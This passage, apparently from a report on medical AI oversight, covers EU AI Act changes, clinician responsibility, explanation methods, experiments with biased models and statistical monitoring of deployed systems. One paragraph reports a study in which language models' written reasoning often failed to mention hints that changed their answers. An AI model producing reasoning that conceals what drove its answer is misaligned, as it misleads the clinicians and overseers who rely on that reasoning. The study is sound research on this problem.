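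These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL and the law firm CMS. The Omnibus also softened a separate rule on training, so organisations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure it.

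The Omnibus could also narrow Article 14 for some devices. A new paragraph, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts, the secondary legislation that will set out these cases. Hogan Lovells points out that the EU's Medical Devices Regulation does not require human oversight. While that remains so, it is hard to see how the Commission could call the regulation's protection equivalent to Article 14.

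### The proposal to take devices out of the Act

A more radical change is still under negotiation. In December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying medical-device law, arguing that the current rules cause unnecessary costs and delay patients' access to devices (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). The proposal would also have largely removed AI-based medical devices from the scope of the AI Act. Hogan Lovells found it unclear whether any duty of human oversight would have survived.

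Parliament and the Council did not adopt this change when they agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026. They exempted machinery from direct application of the Act but gave medical devices only the narrower mechanism, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026). The proposal continued through its own procedure. In September 2026, the TÜV association, which represents German testing and inspection companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the proposal could still take medical devices out of the Act. The association has an interest in the outcome because its members earn money from testing products, but its reading of the proposal matches Hogan Lovells's.

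On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law, and asks the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the Council.

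The final text will need to keep duties on manufacturers as well as on hospitals. Requiring a nurse to supervise a pump does little for the patient if the manufacturer didn't have to build one that she can take over.

### Who answers when an override fails

Critics of human oversight say that it shifts blame to clinicians for failures they had no real chance to prevent. The evidence above partly supports this criticism. If inexperienced readers grade only a fifth of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion is wrong, the manufacturer and hospital can foresee that relying on those readers to catch its mistakes will lead to errors. The NHS representative's description of the London case as a one-off human error shows how easily people blame the last person to handle the record.

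There are also good reasons to keep a person responsible for the decision. The doctors interviewed by Samhammer and colleagues placed responsibility with the attending physician because she knows the patient and has to explain the decision. An AI cannot explain it for her or pay compensation. If nobody is assigned to check an output, everyone may assume that somebody else has checked it. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) compare this with the bystander effect, in which people who witness an emergency fail to help because others are present.

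Bleher and Braun argue that several parties can share responsibility for one treatment without leaving a gap, and that gaps appear when nobody has organised how they share it. German hospitals already divide responsibility this way. The head physician is legally responsible for the department and the management for staff and equipment, while a patient can still sue the attending doctor personally for malpractice. Bleher and Braun also cite the philosopher Daniel Tigard's view that people can be responsible for things they do not directly control, as owners are for damage their pets cause. That comparison fits the hospital better than the nurse, because an owner chooses the animal and can fence it in, while the night-shift nurse chose neither the pump nor the number of patients in her care.

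The six conditions suggest a fairer division of responsibility. The manufacturer should answer for whether users can see a problem and whether the stop function works, and the hospital for time, training, authority and access to the record. The clinician should answer for her judgement when those conditions were in place. This is close to the American Medical Association's division between developers, healthcare organisations and physicians, mentioned earlier.

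Such a division could tempt a clinician to blame the workload for her own carelessness. The hospital can limit this by recording how long she had, what the screen showed and whether she raised a concern. These records would also protect her if the conditions were poor. They may feel like surveillance, so staff should know in advance who can see them and why.

The clinician with 60 drafts an hour should also be able to hold the queue when she cannot check it, before anything goes wrong and without having to prove that a particular draft is dangerous. The messages would then go out late, and the hospital would have to find another clinician or send fewer drafts. Withdrawing the system altogether is a larger decision that someone else usually makes (see "Monitoring, stopping and restarting a system in use").

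## What explanations add to control

A clinician can override an AI only if she notices that something may be wrong, and regulators have hoped that explanations would help her notice. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. For example, a radiologist can disregard a flag if she sees that the AI flagged the X-ray because of a text label in its corner.

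For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. The explanation reflects how the model reached its output.
2. The clinician understands the explanation.
3. The explanation reveals the error when the output is wrong.
4. The clinician acts on what she has seen.

An explanation also helps only if someone looks at it, so even a perfect one would not prevent a miss when the X-ray reader clears a film without a radiologist.

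### Heat maps, feature attributions and similar cases

A heat map is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that raised the model's score. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical images. The most common method, Grad-CAM, appeared in 20 of them. It uses a set of coarse grids that an image network computes shortly before its answer, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Grad-CAM measures how much the score for "pneumonia" would rise if the values in a grid rose, and uses the result as that grid's weight. If Aₖ(i) is the value of grid k at square i and wₖ is the grid's weight, the heat at that square is:

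heat(i) = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ(i))

In many networks, the grid behind a heatmap is only seven squares wide, so on a film that covers 35 cm of the chest, each square is about 5 cm wide. The smooth colours of the finished map hide this coarseness. A bright patch over the right lung cannot show whether the network responded to a nodule, a rib or a wire lying on the patient's skin.

Feature attribution does something similar for models that use measurements. It divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model predicts a patient's insulin dose from her glucose and her weight. With typical values for both, it predicts 10 units. With her own glucose and a typical weight it predicts 14, with her own weight and a typical glucose it predicts 12, and with both of her own values it predicts 18. The method has to divide the extra 8 units between the two inputs. The most widely used rule, the Shapley value,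 averages what each input adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

glucose: ½[(14 − 10) + (18 − 12)] = 5 units

weight: ½[(12 − 10) + (18 − 14)] = 3 units

With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations, so software estimates the values from a sample. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a variant that reports joint effects separately. In the example, it would assign 4 units to glucose, 2 to weight and 2 to the combination. A hospital in Shanghai has used their system since December 2022. Its doctors can open a list of the ten items that mattered most to a recommended dose.

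An attribution describes the model, not the patient's body. If weight added 3 units to the prediction, the patient would not necessarily need 3 units less if she lost weight, though doctors may read the attribution that way.

A third method shows the clinician a similar case. In an experiment with 220 American doctors, some saw the patient's chest X-ray next to a typical X-ray of the diagnosis the AI suggested, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Doctors are used to comparing X-rays, so this method needs little training. But two X-rays can be similar in many ways, and the doctor does not know which similarities the model used.

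### Whether the explanation reflects the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for heat maps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and drew the maps again. If a map hardly changes, it cannot have depended on that learning. In the second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so there was nothing real to learn, and compared the maps with those of properly trained networks. Two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed. Their maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, which probably made them look convincing. Plain Grad-CAM passed, but passing shows only that a map depends on the model, and such a map can still leave out something important.

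Arun and colleagues ran such tests on chest X-rays in 2021. They also checked whether the maps matched the areas radiologists had outlined and whether a retrained model produced the same map. All eight methods failed at least one test. Two of the 51 studies in the 2026 review still used one of these methods, guided backpropagation.

Methods that approximate a model have a related problem. LIME, for example, makes many altered copies of an image, records how the model's output changes and fits a simple model to the results. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a study that applied LIME to three networks for detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. All three were more than 82% accurate, but LIME marked partly different brain regions for each. The networks may have relied on different regions, or LIME may have approximated some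 of them badly, and a doctor who sees only one of these explanations cannot tell which.

Making explanations more sensible can make them less faithful to the model. He and colleagues asked three specialists to review their explanations, then added constraints so that the explanations agreed with medical knowledge. The share of items that the experts considered fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the dosing model. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down from 6 units to 3, and his glucose after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose, while in the constrained version it raised the dose, as a doctor would expect. He and colleagues treat the original as a mistake in the explanation, and it may have been one. But if the dosing model had learned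 the wrong relationship, the original explanation was accurate and the correction hid the model's fault.

Language models can write out their reasoning, which is easier to read than a heat map. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether this reasoning reveals what led to an answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer.

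Both models are now out of date, so these percentages may not apply to current ones. But a hospital can run the same test on any model by adding a wrong diagnosis to a referral letter and seeing whether the model adopts it. If the answer changes but the written reasoning mentions only the patient's symptoms, a doctor should not rely on that reasoning to show where the answer came from. She can still check each stated fact against the record, which is useful however the model reached its answer.

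### What clinicians understand

Clinicians usually rate explanations well. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 25 of the 33 studies that measured understanding reported a positive effect, mostly based on clarity ratings. However, one of the more reliable studies tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output and found that they often overestimated their understanding. In another, 28 clinicians assessed cases of possible breast cancer using increasingly detailed explanations. The added detail made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate.

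The evidence behind the high ratings is also weak. The median study in the review had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues judged about 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

### An experiment with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested all of this together in a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states to take part online. Each participant read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

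According to The Hospitalist, participants assessed the first two cases without AI to establish their normal accuracy, the next six with an AI's ratings for the three diseases, and the ninth with advice from a hypothetical colleague. A randomly chosen group of 226 participants saw heat maps along with the AI's ratings, and the other 231 saw only the ratings.

Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that Jabbour and colleagues had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. The researchers considered this obvious and expected participants to notice it and ignore the rating.

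| | Ratings only | Ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 73% | 73% |
| Change with the standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Change with a biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models made clinicians less accurate. Heat maps recovered only about a fifth of that loss, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without heat maps, most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases their patients did not have.

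The maps revealed the fault to anyone who could read them, so the problem must have been in understanding them or acting on them. Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. A clinician who has never heard of this problem has little reason to find highlighted bones suspicious, especially as pneumonia is common in very old people. Others may have noticed something odd and followed the rating anyway, but the accuracy figures cannot distinguish them from those who missed the fault.

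The participants were younger than average, and radiologists might have understood the maps better. The study was also an online survey, whereas a doctor on a ward can go back and examine the patient. But the researchers chose an obvious fault. A map that highlights the correct lung for the wrong reason would be much harder to question.

### Prescribing for sepsis

Intensive-care doctors responded to feature attributions in much the same way. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 of them to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for simulated sepsis patients. Each doctor saw no advice for some patients and, for others, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with a list of the inputs that had influenced it most.

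The AI's recommendation alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no advice, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted them by 85 ml. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice than doctors who did not, so asking clinicians whether explanations help is a poor way to find out. Some doctors remarked that the inputs listed in the explanation made no physiological sense. Since nobody knows the right dose in sepsis, the experiment could measure how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether they prescribed better.

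A newer experiment included advice that was clearly wrong. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and saw a supposed AI's recommendation for each. Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. A screen also showed four kinds of explanation, including the most important inputs and the three training examples that had supposedly influenced the AI most.

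The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the times they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, recorded 37% more fixations on the AI's recommendation when it was unsafe, but no more on the explanations. The doctors also did not look back at the monitor or chart more often. They seem to have recognised the dose as wrong from what they already knew about the patient.

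The unsafe doses were extreme, so doctors would probably catch fewer errors in practice. Because every doctor had the explanations on screen, the experiment cannot show how they would have done without them. All 38 doctors also had to make their own assessment before seeing the advice, and the experiment suggests that this may protect patients more than an explanation shown afterwards.

### Better average accuracy without better control

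The experiment with 220 doctors shows how an explanation can be useful without helping anyone catch an error. As an explanation, one group saw a similar film and the other saw boxes drawn around the abnormal areas. The researchers created the advice and explanations themselves. The advice was correct for six of each doctor's eight films and wrong for two.

| | Boxes on the film | Similar film |
|---|---|---|
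| Doctors' accuracy when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Doctors' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference in the second row may be due to chance. Doctors with boxes accepted the advice more readily whether it was right or wrong. With advice that is right three times in four, they would be correct about 76% of the time, compared with 71% with similar films, because most of the advice is right. They would still accept about three-quarters of the wrong advice. A hospital that looked only at the average would choose the boxes and might wrongly conclude that they made the AI safer.

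The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation is better than none. It does show that a hospital should measure how often clinicians reject wrong advice. If explanations help with control, they should increase that rate, and average accuracy cannot show whether they do.

In the 2026 review, 23 of 34 studies reported that explanations improved decisions, but only six directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong output. Of those six, two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed 86% of the outputs that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

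### More favourable results

The two safety tests with good results used designs that make it harder to accept the output at a glance, rather than ordinary explanations. One used "frictional" AI, which deliberately makes the clinician stop and think, and the other gave contrasting explanations that the clinician had to weigh against each other. These results fit the earlier evidence that how a system presents its output affects automation bias.

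The insulin study by He and colleagues also partly favours explanations. Eight doctors prescribed for 40 patients, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. Their average error, measured against a panel of specialists, was 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the dose and 0.89 with the dose and explanation. Less experienced doctors improved most. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The doctors also saw the same patients each time, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

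In ten cases, the researchers kept the AI's dose but replaced the explanation with nonsense. The benefit shrank or reversed, particularly for junior doctors. They were evidently reading the explanations, which is a good sign, but a bad explanation could lead them away from a reasonable dose. The benefit score also counted confidence, so part of the decline may have been justified doubt, since a senseless explanation ought to make a doctor less sure.

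Other recent evidence is mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that compared performance with and without explanations. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Some studies found that explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust in it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, cites an experiment in which explanations improved clinicians' overall ability to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones.

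How much an explanation helps seems to depend on the kind of error. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One kind of explanation let them check individual lesions on the scan and find local mistakes, but not check how the system had combined the lesions into a stage. A hospital should therefore choose an explanation for a particular error it expects and test whether the explanation exposes that error.

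### When clinicians ignore a correct alarm

Explanations might also help when people fail to act on correct AI alerts. In Copenhagen, an AI listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a likely cardiac arrest. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) report in *To explain or not to explain?* that dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests. Without chest compressions, survival is unlikely after 15 minutes. On recorded calls, the AI detected more cases than the dispatchers did, and sooner. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who did not.

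The system gave no reason or confidence level for its alerts. If it had displayed the caller's words "he's snoring strangely", a dispatcher might have recognised the gasping that often follows a cardiac arrest and asked about it at once. The dispatcher could read such an explanation quickly and easily check it with the caller, who would still be on the line.

Nobody has shown that explanations would make the dispatchers more likely to act on an alert. Hildt notes that no study has investigated why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts. Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of the calls, and the AI raised many false alarms, which would make anyone reluctant to act. Ud Din and colleagues describe a hospital that gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with heat maps as explanations during real care, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

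### Faults that developers found

The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from developers using them to look for faults before a model reaches patients. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model trained on the same data contained a human-readable rule that lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma.

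A rule-based model trained on hospital data learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the data because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to send such patients home would have deprived them of that treatment. The researchers decided against using a neural network trained on the same data because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see.

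Testing accuracy on more records from the same source would not have revealed the danger. The asthma patients in those records had also gone to intensive care, so a model that rated them low risk would have scored better than one that did not.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with an interpretable model that adds up a separate term for each input. If p is the probability of death, the model has roughly this form:

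ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

A doctor can look at each term on its own. An asthma term of −0.7, for example, would halve the predicted odds of death, and she would see at once that something was wrong. Developers can then change that term without changing the others. Setting it to zero is only a partial repair, because the model would then ignore asthma, and the records do not show how asthma patients would have done without intensive care. On the pneumonia data, this model was about as accurate as much less readable ones.

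Image models built to detect COVID-19 had a different fault. Many developers took their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and their other X-rays from another. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed that models trained this way could separate the two groups almost perfectly by using differences between the collections. Heat maps and artificially altered images suggested that the models relied on text markers in the corners, the edges of the X-rays and the way patients were positioned. The models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

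Here a test at another hospital was enough to show that the models failed. The explanations added the likely cause, so developers could try to fix it, for instance by removing the markers or collecting both kinds of film from the same hospitals. Even a test at another hospital might not have exposed the problem with the asthma rule if that hospital also sent asthma patients to intensive care. Testing might also fail to reveal that a model had learned to underestimate heart failure in women from records in which doctors had underdiagnosed it, because the test records would probably contain the same mistake.

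Developers can use explanations better than clinicians can. They can compare thousands of images, find out where the data came from and test a suspicion by altering an image. They also need to find a fault only once, whereas a clinician would have to recognise it again with every patient, often within a minute or two. The bedside experiments therefore do not contradict the asthma and COVID-19 cases, but they suggest that explanation belongs mainly in development and investigation. The Controllable AI proposal gives it a similar role, as one of several ways to notice a fault.

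### Validation or explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should care more about whether good evidence supports an AI's accuracy than about whether anyone can explain its output. Doctors rely on trials even when they cannot fully explain how a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand lithium. Plausible explanations have also misled them. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats because they reasonably expected this to prevent sudden death, until a trial found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

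In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion about current methods, arguing that explanations of individual outputs are too unreliable to justify trusting those outputs. A heat map shows which area of an image a model responded to, but not what in that area it responded to, and people tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation instead, and saw explanation methods as useful mainly for developers who want to examine a model as a whole.

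Later experiments mostly support their position on the bedside question. Their comparison with aspirin is less convincing, because aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can change with a new scanner or a different mix of patients. The asthma case also shows that some forms of validation are not enough. A trial that sent low-risk patients home would have exposed the rule, but patients would have died in it. Reading the rule first was cheaper and safer. Validation and explanation therefore complement each other during development, and the dispute is about whether patients and clinicians are owed an explanation even if it does not make care safer.

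One argument for explanations starts from consent. Hildt describes the view that people need adequate knowledge of their options to make their own decisions, and that an AI without explanations leaves them only the choice of whether to rely on it. Critics reply that patients already agree to treatments nobody can fully explain. In most cases, a patient probably needs to know that an AI was involved, how often it is wrong for people like her, whether a clinician checked the result and what her other options are. None of this requires an account of the model's reasoning. But she also needs to know what the model was designed to achieve. If it recommends the treatment with the best chance of survival and she cares more about staying at home, its accuracy does not settle what she should do.

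A stronger reason to explain decisions is contestability, a person's ability to challenge them. Suppose a risk score puts a woman too low on the list for a scan. She can correct the mistake if she learns that the score counted her as a non-smoker, but she has nothing to dispute if she learns only that the score is 92% accurate. The explanation has to be faithful, because an attribution that names the wrong input would lead her to look for the error in the wrong place. For such decisions, a score with a published formula has a clear advantage over a more complex model explained afterwards, unless the complex model is considerably more accurate.

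To establish accountability after an injury, investigators need to know what data the system received, which version was running, what it displayed and what people did next. An explanation can suggest a cause for them to test, but it is easier to manipulate than records made at the time. The manufacturer often chooses the explanation method, and Amann and colleagues warn that vendors could make a system look fairer than it is by using technically accurate explanations that omit something important.

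Official guidance is less strict about explanation than the debate suggests. According to Amann and colleagues, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group considers explainability useful but not necessary for trustworthy AI. When a system cannot provide explanations, the group asks for other kinds of transparency, such as documentation of the data and openness about the system's limits. That seems a sensible minimum for medical AI, with a stricter rule for decisions that patients may want to challenge.

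Explanation and control contribute different things at each stage:

| | What explanation contributes | What control contributes |
|---|---|---|
| In design | Exposes shortcuts and misleading patterns that accuracy on similar data can hide | Restricts what the system may do, and keeps it out of use if it exceeds its failure bound |
| At the bedside | May help a clinician check a specific finding or accept a correct alarm, but does not reliably expose wrong advice | Lets her reject the output, and limits the harm from errors she does not notice |
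| After an incident | Suggests causes for investigators to test | Stops the system, moves its work to people and preserves the records |
| In answering a patient | Gives her grounds that she can check and dispute, if the explanation is faithful | Gives her someone who can correct the record or change the decision |

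## Monitoring, stopping and restarting a system in use

A radiologist who rejects a wrong flag from an AI system protects that patient, but she cannot tell from one X-ray whether the system now misses three times as many findings as it did last year. Such a change is visible only across thousands of X-rays, so someone has to keep measuring the system's performance, stop it when it exceeds its failure bound, and decide when it may restart.

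Drift is a change over time in patients, data or practice that can alter how well a model works, even if nobody changes the model itself. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or a laboratory may replace a blood test. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months. The models, their thresholds and their intended uses stayed the same, so the changes in behaviour came from the conditions around them.

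### What to watch

| What to watch | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as image brightness or patients' ages | A new scanner or a different mix of patients | The change may not affect accuracy |
| Outputs, such as the share of films cleared | A jump after a software update | The share can stay at 25% while the system clears the wrong films |
| Overrides | Advice that clinicians often reject | The rate also falls when clinicians stop checking |
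| Outcomes, such as later cancer diagnoses | Errors that harmed patients | Diagnoses arrive late or never, and treatment can change the outcome |
| Results by patient group | A high miss rate that the average hides | Small groups produce few errors to count |

The system's inputs and outputs are available immediately, but patient outcomes take longer. *Validation is not enough* reports that outcomes usually arrived within hours or days in acute care and after weeks for imaging. A lung tumour that the X-ray reader misses might not be found for a year, and if another hospital finds it, the first hospital may never hear of it.

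Checking a model's predictions against an earlier outcome can give early warning of a problem. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking a model that predicts 30-day survival against survival at five days. But the earlier outcome can change when the later one does not. For example, a drug that keeps dying patients alive for another week would change five-day survival but not 30-day survival.

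A hospital can compare an AI's results across groups only if it records which group each case belongs to. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of an AI that screens for diabetic eye disease. Developers may test it on a wide range of patients and cameras, but hospitals may then use it mainly with poor cameras. Nobody can measure that shift if the records don't show which camera took each picture.

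### When treatment makes a correct warning look wrong

Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients and issues warnings for 100 of them. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 10 of the other 900. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations. The records then show deterioration after only 10 of the 100 warnings, instead of 40. They also show 20 deteriorations in total, only half of them with a warning, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 50% when it is really 80%.

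Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and the measured share of warnings that were correct was about 65% too low, although the model had not changed. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain or abandon a model because it was working.

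A model's monitoring figures can also change when clinicians start to trust it more or less. In a simulation in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), a chart that only counted wrong predictions raised many extra false alarms after such a change in trust.

A hospital could withhold warnings from a few randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them. This gives an honest measure, but Ansari and colleagues point out that it becomes hard to defend once clinicians rely on the warnings. They propose estimating how many deteriorations the warnings prevented and adding them back:

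true share of correct warnings = observed share + (deteriorations prevented ÷ warnings)

In the example, this is 10% + 30/100, or 40%. If the hospital wrongly believed that treatment had prevented only 15 deteriorations, it would calculate 25%. A good estimate requires that there be no unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients, which nobody can verify.

The count of missed cases does not have this problem. Among the 900 patients without a warning, 10 deteriorate whether or not the model is in use, as long as it influences care only through its warnings. The equivalent group for the X-ray reader is the films it clears, because a cleared film prompts no treatment. The hospital can therefore measure misses among those films directly, provided that someone checks them.

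### Auditing the cleared films

Radiology departments normally check quality by comparing one radiologist's report with another's. Nash and colleagues note that this is impossible when no radiologist reads the film, and that staff report too few device incidents for a hospital to rely on those reports. They propose that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared films, which is similar to the unmarked sample suggested earlier.

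Suppose the example hospital reads 300 cleared films a month, which takes about ten hours. At its bound of 1 miss per 1,000, it should expect 0.3 misses a month. If the true rate triples, it should expect 0.9. If p is the miss rate, the chance that the audit finds none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰:

- at 1 per 1,000: 0.999³⁰⁰ = 74%
- at 3 per 1,000: 0.997³⁰⁰ = 41%

About two in five audits would therefore find no misses even if the system missed three times as much as the hospital allows. A single miss is also weak evidence, because an audit finds at least one in 26% of months when the system misses exactly as much as the hospital allows. If the hospital waited for two misses in the same month, it would have a false alarm about once in 27 months, but it would detect the tripled rate in only 23% of months.

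Reading more films only partly helps. An audit of 1,000 films has a 95% chance of containing at least one miss at the tripled rate, but also a 63% chance at the permitted rate. If the radiologists read all 2,500 films that the AI clears in a month and treated six or more misses as an alarm, they would detect the tripled rate in 76% of months and have a false alarm in 4% of months at the permitted rate, but the AI would no longer save them any reading.

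Misses within a single patient group are even harder to detect. If 30 of the 300 films come from a group with a miss rate of 5 per 1,000, 86% of monthly audits will find no miss in that group. The hospital could read extra films from groups it is worried about and count them separately. It should also allow for auditors' mistakes. If they recognise only four in five of the AI's misses, a measured rate of 0.8 per 1,000 means a true rate of 1 per 1,000.

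### The cumulative-sum chart

A better use of the same 300 films is to carry the evidence over from one month to the next. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score that rises with each miss and falls slightly with each correct clearance. E. S. Page devised it in 1954, and Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, describe a version for yes-or-no results. After film t, the score is:

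C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + W)

If c₀ is the acceptable miss rate and c₁ is the rate that the hospital wants to detect, the weight W is:

- after a miss: ln(c₁/c₀)
- after a correct clearance: ln((1 − c₁)/(1 − c₀))

With miss rates of 1 and 3 per 1,000, a miss adds 1.10 to the score and a correct clearance subtracts 0.002, so it takes about 550 correct clearances to cancel one miss. The score cannot go below zero, because otherwise a long period of good performance would push it far down and delay the alarm when performance worsened.

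Suppose the alarm limit is 2 and the score is zero when the audit finds a miss. The miss raises the score to 1.10, and the score then falls to 0.70 over the next 200 films. A second miss raises it to 1.80, and it falls to 1.50 over the next 150. A third miss raises it to 2.59, which sets off the alarm.

The limit determines how the hospital trades false alarms against delay. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the choice in terms of two averages, the number of cases before a false alarm and the number before a true one. For an audit of 300 films a month, with the score starting at zero, they work out roughly as follows:

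| Alarm limit | Time to a false alarm at 1 per 1,000 | Time to an alarm at 3 per 1,000 | Findings the AI has missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 1 month | 8 |
| 2 | 25 months | 4 months | 28 |
| 3 | 7½ years | 6 months | 47 |

The last column counts misses among all 2,500 films that the AI clears each month, most of which nobody audits. A limit of 1 is no better than reacting to every miss. With a limit of 3, the hospital would almost never have a false alarm, but the AI would miss findings in 47 patients before the hospital acted.

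A larger audit can detect a problem sooner with nearly the same false-alarm rate. If the hospital read 1,000 films a month and set the limit at 3, it would have a false alarm about every 27 months and detect the tripled rate in about two months. About 14 findings would have been missed by the time of the alarm, compared with 28 when reading 300 films with a limit of 2. Reading the extra 700 films takes 23 hours a month, and the hospital has to decide whether earlier detection is worth that time.

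Because no simple formula gives the right limit for every case, Hubig and colleagues recommend simulating many runs at the acceptable error rate, noting the highest score in each, and choosing a limit that only a few runs exceed, such as 5%. They also found that in hospitals with seven relevant patients a year, most charts raised no alarm within the year, even when care had become worse. Small hospitals that use the same AI would do better to pool their audits.

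Other simulations show a similar trade-off. In *KAISEN* (2026), which tested charts for clinical risk models, doubling the alarm limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11 over 48 runs, but the charts detected the change in 38 runs instead of 41, and the average delay roughly doubled. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) simulated a hospital that checks 100 CT images a day. When the share of unsuitable images rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%, a CUSUM raised the alarm after two days. A simpler chart, which flags only days far from the average, took about a week, and the days after its flag looked normal again.

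### The Epic sepsis model

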